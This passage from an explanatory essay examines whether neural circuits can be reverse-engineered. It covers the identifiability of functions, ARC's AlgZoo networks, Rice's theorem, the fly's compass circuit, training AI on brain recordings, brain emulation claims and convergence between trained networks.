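That answer depends on how the observer reads the activity. If slow firing means 1 instead, the same neurons compute the opposite function, which gives 1 when the two inputs match. More recordings from these six neurons would not settle which description is right, but the effect of the third neuron's firing on a muscle or another circuit might. Vlachos and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify the input neurons, the output neurons, the neural code, the timescale and the decoding method before they can identify a function. This ambiguity is the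 reverse of degeneracy, because one organisation has several possible functions.

*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny artificial networks from the Alignment Research Center, sets a standard for explanation that does not depend on naming a function. An explanation must use a network's weights to calculate how often the network will be right, without running it on sample inputs. The networks described in most detail take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. For a network with two neurons and ten weights, such a calculation gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

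A network with 16 neurons and 432 weights was much harder. It was right 95.3 per cent of the time, but ARC could explain only some of its neurons. Two of those neurons, which we can call P and Q, approximately follow these rules when a new number x arrives:

new P = max(0, P + Q)

new Q = max(0, x − P − Q)

If P and Q both start at zero and the numbers are 3, 5 and 4, the pair (P, Q) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). The sum P + Q is 3, then 5, then 5, which is always the largest number so far. P stores the previous maximum, and Q stores how far the newest number exceeds it. The rules for P and Q alone only describe the circuit, and it is this account of what they achieve together that explains it. ARC found similar accounts for three more neurons, but most of the other 11 had denser connections that it could not untangle.

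### Explanation as control

A computer could check every case separately, but for a large network the resulting list would be too long to count as an explanation. The definition in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) includes a limit on length. It is based on the idea that people understand a system if they can fix it. In the paper's model, each node of a circuit stores a symbol and updates it at every step by a fixed rule. An intervention changes the rule at one node for one step.

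The reverse engineer receives the complete wiring and all the rules, and must write a short program. Given a desired behaviour, the program must list the fewest interventions that would achieve it, or report that no list within an agreed size would work. The limit on the program's length prevents it from storing the answer to every possible request.

One of their examples is a network that sends two bits, a and b, to two receivers. The first receiver gets a directly and the second gets b directly. Both also get the "exclusive or" of a and b through a shared link, which lets each receiver work out the bit it is missing. Changing one receiver's direct link is enough to disrupt only that receiver, and changing the shared link is enough to disrupt both. A very short program can work out which link to change because it uses the structure of the network.

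Knowing roughly how the parts of a circuit affect each other may not be enough to choose the right intervention. Suppose that activity H in one group of neurons increases the signals to two brain areas, and activity C in another group reduces them. H is 10, and the goal is for both signals to equal 5. If both signals are H − C, setting C to 5 is enough. But if one is H − C and the other is H/C, C must be 5 for the first and 2 for the second, so the experimenter may need to intervene in two places. Gurushankar and Grover use a similar example to argue that neuroscientists' knowledge of the brain's reward network is still far from meeting their definition.

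They also prove that no algorithm can reverse-engineer every circuit in this sense. Suppose one could, and the desired behaviour is to output 1 when the input is 5. If the algorithm finds that no interventions are needed, the circuit already behaves this way. Any other result means that it does not. The algorithm could therefore determine whether each circuit has this behaviour. If nodes can store fractions with any number of digits, circuits can run any computer program, so the algorithm could also determine whether each program has this behaviour, which is impossible.

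Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can always detect whether a program has a given behaviour, such as outputting 1 when the input is 5. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have. To see why, take any program and write a second one that runs the first and then outputs 1 if the input is 5. The second program has this behaviour if and only if the first eventually stops. An algorithm that could always detect the behaviour could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

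This result is about explanation, not the inverse problem, because the reverse engineer knows the circuit's whole organisation from the start. Particular circuits can still be explained, as the network with two receivers shows. The theorem only rules out a single method that works for every circuit.

The theorem may not apply to brains. If each node can store only a finite number of symbols, the problem becomes decidable. Real neurons are noisy and seem unlikely to store numbers with unlimited precision, so a finite model is probably more realistic. But an algorithm that is certain to finish may still take too long, because even a small circuit has an enormous number of joint states.

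The definition is also stricter than most uses of "explain". An engineer can explain the 6502 without knowing the fewest changes that would make it perform an arbitrary new task. But Gurushankar and Grover show that other definitions lead to the same difficulty. For example, if nodes have unlimited precision, no algorithm can determine for every circuit whether a chosen node will ever become active.

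### Whether a brain can be divided into parts

Schierwagen also argues that researchers cannot explain a brain by dividing it into parts. He starts from the idea of a nearly decomposable system, proposed by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends only on their overall behaviour over longer ones. Researchers can therefore study the parts separately and combine the results. Schierwagen argues that this fails for the brain because its parts interact strongly and nonlinearly.

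This argument is independent of ill-posedness. Researchers might know every connection in a circuit and still find no useful way to divide it into modules. A circuit might also consist of neatly separated modules even though its connections cannot be inferred from the available recordings.

Two neurons that excite each other with strength k show what strong interactions do:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + kx₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + kx₁

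Suppose x₁ starts at 1 and x₂ at 0. If k is 0.01, the first neuron's activity after one unit of time is almost exactly what it would be if the neuron were alone. If k is 0.9, it is about 43 per cent higher. Studying the neurons separately would therefore be misleading. But the sum S = x₁ + x₂ and the difference D = x₁ − x₂ follow

dS/dt = −(1 − k)S,  dD/dt = −(1 + k)D

Neither equation contains the other quantity, however large k is. The circuit therefore divides perfectly into two patterns of activity, even when strong interactions prevent us from treating its neurons separately.

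This example is linear, whereas Schierwagen's argument concerns strongly nonlinear systems, but some of those can be usefully decomposed too. Transistors are strongly nonlinear, and engineers still divide the 6502 into registers and adders. Neurons P and Q in ARC's network interact strongly and nonlinearly with each other, but researchers can study them as a pair because they receive almost nothing from the other neurons. Every useful decomposition is ruled out only if interactions are strong across every possible division of the system, including divisions into patterns of activity, and Schierwagen does not show this for the brain.

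He also points out that one function may be spread over many brain areas and that one area may serve several functions. This is good evidence against matching each mental capacity to its own piece of tissue, but not against decomposition in general, because the adders in the 6502 are distinct parts even though many games use them.

The rest of his case comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described modelling as a relation between a natural system and a formal one. A researcher encodes measurements as symbols, uses the rules of the formal system to derive a result, and decodes that result into a prediction. The model succeeds if the prediction matches what the natural system does. The researcher chooses what to measure and how to encode it, and neither system determines those choices.

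Rosen calls a system simple if a computer can simulate all its models. A complex system, in his sense, has some models that no computer can simulate, and it contains "impredicative loops", in which the parts depend on the whole for their definition. Dividing the system breaks these loops and destroys its complexity. Schierwagen considers the brain complex in this sense and concludes that reverse engineering "must necessarily fail".

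The weak step is placing the brain in this class. Schierwagen identifies no impredicative loop in any neural circuit, and no model of a neural circuit that a computer could not simulate. Ordinary feedback is not enough to place the brain in this class, since a computer can easily simulate the two neurons above. Even if a computer could not simulate some models of the brain, other models might explain particular circuits well. Schierwagen also concludes that the brain has no "natural" decomposition, but a system that researchers can divide in several ways may have several useful explanations.

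### The fly's compass

Researchers have reverse-engineered part of the fruit fly's brain with some success, so it provides a direct test. Imaging experiments showed that a "bump" of activity moves around a group of neurons as the fly turns. The bump persists in darkness, so it seems to store the fly's heading. Theorists had already proposed a circuit that could do this, called a ring attractor. In this circuit, neurons in a ring excite their neighbours and inhibit those farther away, so one bump suppresses all others and stays in place until an input moves it.

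Pisokas (2021), in *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, worked out from the anatomy that the fly's circuit was organised in this way; the similarity in activity did not show it. Pisokas grouped the neurons into four types, listed the places where they could form synapses, and drew each connection as an arrow. Pisokas then merged neurons that did the same job, partly using recordings of which neurons were active together.

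The circuit forms a ring of eight, although this is not obvious in the tissue. One structure has nine compartments on each side of the brain and another has eight segments, but neurons from the first and ninth compartments connect to the same segment, which closes the ring. One type of neuron spreads inhibition evenly around the ring. P-EN neurons excite the two neighbouring segments, and P-EG neurons send excitation back to their own segment.

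Pisokas then built a simulation to find out what each type of neuron contributes. When there was a visual landmark, the bump followed a real fly's recorded turns with an average delay of 100 milliseconds. Silencing the P-EG neurons did not affect this tracking, but earlier simulations had shown that they help keep the bump stable when there is no landmark. This account therefore explains how the circuit works and predicts the effect of removing a part, even though the circuit is nonlinear and full of feedback. It is a counterexample, at least for this part of a brain, to Schierwagen's claim that reverse engineering must fail.

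The task was easier than it would be elsewhere because the circuit has fewer than 100 neurons and a very regular structure. Researchers also knew which behaviour the activity tracked and had a theory of how a circuit could produce it, whereas the participants in Vlachos and colleagues' trial had to discover the function themselves.

The explanation is still uncertain. Pisokas assumed that neurons form synapses wherever their endings overlap, and that all synapses between the same two types are equally strong. A computer then searched for connection strengths that would make the simulation work as a ring attractor. The simulation shows that this wiring can support a ring attractor, but the evidence that it does so in a fly comes mainly from the recordings of the moving bump.

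## Building AI systems modelled on the brain

Schierwagen meant his paper partly as a warning to engineers. He concludes that researchers must abandon the assumption that they can understand and duplicate a brain by reverse engineering. But his final advice is milder than premise 5 in the reconstruction, according to which machines copied from the brain rest on a false presupposition. He asks only that researchers eventually re-examine goals such as "brain-like intelligence" in light of what complex natural systems are like. His closing argument relies on the claim that brains have no natural parts, not on the inverse problem. The work on the fly's compass calls that claim into question.

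Whether ill-posedness hinders engineers depends on what they want to copy. They may want to reproduce something a brain does, such as recognising speech. A far more ambitious aim, called whole brain emulation, is to reproduce how one particular brain works. Engineers can also borrow a general principle from brains and use it in a machine that is otherwise quite different.

Only emulation needs anything like a unique answer to the inverse problem. Someone building a speech recogniser can use any circuit that recognises speech, so having many possible circuits helps. Someone borrowing a principle may need to know very little about the circuit. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) cites an early brain-inspired design, Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 neocognitron, which took from the visual cortex the idea of looking for the same simple features all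 over an image. Fukushima did not need to know the strength of any real connection between neurons, and the idea would have been useful even if neuroscientists had later found that animals see in some other way.

### Models that agree on the recordings and differ elsewhere

Reproducing what a brain does is harder than it sounds if the engineer works from recordings. Suppose an animal has to remember a number c, and a recorded neuron's activity stays at c for the ten time steps of each trial. A model with a single unit that keeps its own value,

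m(t) = m(t − 1)

fits this recording exactly. So does a chain of ten units in which each unit copies the value that the previous one had a step earlier, if the model's output is the sum of all ten. The number moves along the chain, and the sum is c at every step from 1 to 10. In a trial of 20 steps, the single unit still holds the number at the end, but the chain's output drops to zero at step 11.

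If the finished product never has to store information for more than ten steps, either model is good enough. Otherwise, the engineer can run both for more steps and keep the one that works. Finding out which model resembles the animal, however, requires longer recordings from it.

Huang, Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that had learned tasks instead of imitating recordings (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). For each task, they trained 50 networks of 128 units from different starting weights, and stopped training each network once its error was low. They then doubled the length of the trial or the delay within it. Networks with similar errors in training could have quite different errors in the longer trials.

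*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, even though they produced the same outputs in training. The networks' activity in response to familiar stimuli partly predicted which kind of solution each had reached.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search for networks that solve a task in unusual ways, by penalising each new network if its activity resembles that of earlier ones. The resulting networks tended to store information in changing patterns of activity, as the chain does, instead of in steady states. Some performed better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions absent from their training.

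### Training AI systems on brain recordings

Several teams now use brain recordings to train AI systems directly. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) does this with a speech model that has already learned from ordinary audio. The researchers feed the model recordings that people heard during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through slow changes in blood oxygen. They add a layer that converts the model's output into a predicted fMRI response, then adjust most of the model's weights to make the prediction more accurate.

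*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that models tuned on several people's brain responses predicted brain activity better across individuals and improved at tasks that depend on the meaning of speech. In *BrainWavLM* (2025), a model tuned on one person's responses also predicted other people's responses better than the original model did. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI also improved predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, so the models are probably not just learning the quirks of a scanner.

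None of these projects had to infer which neurons connect to which. But Lewis and colleagues describe the gains in AI performance from brain data as modest so far, and warn that some may have little to do with the brain. Training a model to match extra data can work like regularisation, and even structured noise may help a little. Comparing a brain-tuned model with one tuned on unrelated recordings would show how much of a gain comes from the brain data.

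Lewis and colleagues analysed a linear model to find out when brain data should help. In the model, an input x, such as an image, determines the right answer to a task, apart from some noise. The brain responds to a smaller number of features, each a weighted sum of the entries in x, and the recordings are noisy mixtures of those features. The AI system first learns from the recordings which features the brain responds to. It then learns the task, with a penalty for relying on anything else in the input.

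This method does not have a unique solution. If the brain's features are x₁ and x₂, a model with the features x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can produce the same recordings, because the same recordings can be written as mixtures of either pair. No amount of data will reveal which pair the brain uses. But both pairs show that the brain ignores x₃, which is the only information the method needs. Lewis and colleagues found that, with plenty of data, the benefit comes entirely from parts of the input that the brain ignores.

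They also calculated how many extra task examples the recordings are worth. With unlimited data of both kinds, the value approaches

σ²(d − k)² / (d m²)

where d is the number of entries in the input, k is the number of recorded brain features, σ² is the variance of the noise in the task, and m measures how much the task depends on features that are missing from the recordings. If d = 100, k = 10, σ² = 1 and m = 0.1, the recordings are worth 8,100 task examples. If m is 0.5, they are worth only 324. Brain data therefore helps most when ordinary examples are scarce and the recorded features suit the task. Because recordings are expensive, Lewis and colleagues conclude that they are worth collecting only under narrow conditions and in small amounts. Real brains and tasks are far from linear, so the numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

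Stanford University plans to collect much more data. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten recording campaigns that will supply data for a single predictive model of the human brain. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Scientists record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner and, separately, with magnetoencephalography. Neither method can resolve individual neurons, but a model could still predict ordinary activity without that detail, and the variety of tasks should rule out some wrong models. However, the project also aims to guide personalised treatment of brain disorders, which, as with surrogate brains, requires more than a good fit to recordings.

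### Emulating a particular brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

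Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, describes the task in the same terms as Schierwagen in *Inverse Problem*: "In its most general form, brain emulation is an inverse problem." It adds that external observations are enough if the goal is only to reproduce behaviour, but that reproducing a brain's experience would require considering its internal structure and states. It also says that the formal problem has received little attention so far.

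Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities and compare each with the state of the field in 2008:

| Capability | Progress by 2025 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | Imaging of nearly all neurons in larval zebrafish, and of about a million cortical neurons in mice | Any method that captures single spikes from over 90 per cent of a brain's neurons at once |
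| Mapping structure | Several complete fruit fly connectomes; cost per neuron down from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for larval zebrafish | Labels for the molecules that affect how cells and synapses behave; cheap correction of errors in mammalian maps |
| Emulation and embodiment | Worm models that reproduce specific behaviours; whole-brain fly models that reproduce known circuit dynamics | Activity and wiring from the same animal; neuromodulators in most models; agreed tests of success |

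They also say that recordings without stimulation often cannot determine a model's parameters, and that researchers need experiments that disturb chosen neurons. This is harder because anatomists have to slice up a brain to map its synapses, so all recording and stimulation must come first. If two models based on the map later fit the data equally well, researchers can no longer use that brain for the experiment that would distinguish them. Using a different animal may not help, because individuals differ, as the crabs did.

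An emulation doesn't need every detail of the brain to be identifiable. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's two-group circuit, for example, mistakenly swapping two neurons' gains would matter only if something affected one neuron and not the other. The possible solutions to the inverse problem can therefore differ, but only in ways that never matter under the conditions the emulation will face. Meeting this requirement takes less than complete knowledge of the circuit, but far more than a good fit to recordings.

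A dispute in 2026 showed how easily people can mistake realistic behaviour for emulation. In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, with wiring taken from electron microscopy. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, though its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the project "very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the announcement prompted Bing Brunton to post the study in which a simulated fly with a worm's brain walked realistically. Carboncopies responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

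In September, after the release of another fly connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations with available source code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on a single music track and failed on others. Like the ten-unit chain, the demonstration worked only under the conditions used to fit it.

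These models can still be useful to neuroscientists. Most published connectome simulations have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, but connectomes have saved years of work by ruling out experiments that do not fit the wiring.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that researchers are unlikely to succeed in emulating a brain without understanding how it works. In the approach he doubts, they would map the wiring, measure how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and run the result on a computer. Byrnes would also start with a wiring map, or connectome, but would use it to work out the brain's learning algorithms and other functions. Programmers would write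 these as readable software, then fill in one person's memories and skills from that person's brain scan.

One of Byrnes's examples is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes while a baby suckles. Their behaviour is easy to describe, and a programmer could reproduce the pulses in a few lines of code. But researchers took decades to explain how the cells produce them, because the cells coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. In another example, an animal learns to avoid a new food that made it sick hours earlier. The molecular changes that seem to make this possible last for three to eight hours, so they would confuse an experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds.

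Byrnes worries mainly about what happens when a simulated brain malfunctions. Researchers who know what a part is for can judge whether a missing chemical matters and perhaps find a simple substitute. Without that knowledge, they have a model that does not match the data and very little idea of how to fix it. This argument is practical and does not prove that copying is impossible. Byrnes therefore recommends reverse engineering, which Schierwagen says must fail.

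The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, expects copying to work. Hanson argues that brain cells evolved to process signals reliably, so those signals should be mostly isolated from the rest of a cell's chemistry. Artificial ears already work without copying that chemistry. Byrnes's examples show that the isolation is imperfect, but not how much ignoring the exceptions would harm an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details are necessary. They propose to find out by collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish and flies, animals in which researchers can test what happens when a model leaves a detail out.

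A reader who replied to Byrnes suggested modelling a mouse's behaviour and ignoring its cells. Researchers would film mice, measure their movements in great detail, and train an artificial network to control a simulated mouse in the same way. The reader called this a "functional upload" and argued that the data would indirectly encode at least part of the mechanism that produced them. The network might reproduce what a mouse does under the filmed conditions. But the approach faces the same difficulty as the diary, even with much richer data, unless very few mechanisms can produce everything a mouse does.

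### Hard tasks and similar solutions

Some researchers expect the number of workable mechanisms to be small. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it and the more similar those networks are likely to be. Their contravariance principle could explain why networks trained only to recognise images or sounds predict brain activity, and often predict it better as they improve at the task. If the principle is right, an engineer who solves a hard enough problem may end up with something like the brain's solution without solving the inverse problem.

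Adding a requirement to a task cannot increase the number of solutions, but the remaining solutions may not be alike. Suppose a neuron has two excitatory weights that must add up to 2. Many pairs work, including (1, 1) and (0.8, 1.2). If one weight must also be zero, only (0, 2) and (2, 0) remain, and these are the two original solutions that were farthest apart.

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on tasks that they made harder in several ways, such as requiring a network to remember several things at once. On the harder tasks, the activity of separately trained networks changed over time in more similar ways, and the networks responded more consistently to longer trials, but their connection weights became less similar. Networks trained on a hard task may therefore be a good guide to how a brain's activity evolves while leaving its wiring uncertain. Using larger networks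 or adding penalties on the weights made both the activity and the weights more alike, although the penalties may do this by imposing the same assumption on every network.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a stronger form of convergence for some layered networks. Their argument uses the kink in a threshold-linear neuron's response where its total input crosses zero. Suppose one network has neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂, and another has neurons with inputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Each network's inputs are mixtures of the other's. But the first network's responses have kinks where z₁ or z₂ is zero, and the second's have kinks where z₁ equals z₂ or −z₂. Mixing the responses cannot move the kinks. So if the next layers of the two networks are also mixtures of each other, and every neuron affects them, the individual neurons must match.

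A second theorem extends this result to earlier layers. If the final layers of two networks are mixtures of each other, the neurons in their earlier layers also match, apart from order and scale. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

As with Albertini and Sontag's theorem, the difficulty is that the networks must be minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant neurons. The theorem also assumes that training does not produce certain rare combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still have to find out whether brains and trained networks meet these conditions. They suggest that evolution may favour minimal brains because they use less energy, but the crab and fly circuits show that living systems can also tolerate a lot of variation.

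Their result for networks that match only approximately is also sensitive to error. It guarantees that the fraction of matching neurons in an earlier layer is at least

1 − e²P / ((1 − θ)²n)

where e is the mismatch at the final layer, n is the number of neurons in the earlier layer, and θ is how closely two neurons must agree to count as matching. P depends on how much each layer can magnify an error. If five layers can each double it, P is 4⁵, or 1,024. With 100 neurons and θ = 0.9, a mismatch of 0.01 guarantees that about 90 per cent of the neurons match. A mismatch of 0.1 guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the real values for common types of network.

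He et al. found circuits of different sizes in trained networks with the same perfect accuracy. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, but one feature largely persisted across training runs: the neurons that produced the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others. Such recurring features are good candidates for general principles, and engineers can borrow them without knowing which complete solution a brain uses.

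Apparent differences between circuits can also come from the method used to find them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They used an automated method to search each model for a small set of internal connections that could do this. They ran the search three times for each of several word groups, ranging from common to rare, and obtained 75 circuits.

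Much of the variety among the circuits came from the search, since even repeated searches with the same group of words gave different circuits. Those for rare words looked specialised because they were larger and contained different connections, but connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections common to most groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common words made no reliable difference.

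To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the text and answering from memory. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms. However, the tests could have missed very small differences between the language models' circuits, or differences within a single component.

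Makou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about counting circuits as evidence for premise 2, because two lists of connections may describe the same mechanism, particularly if a network has several routes for the same information. But the team compared circuits within a single model. The networks studied by He and colleagues were trained separately, so they may have different mechanisms. A brain and an AI system have much less in common than two copies of one small network trained on the same task.
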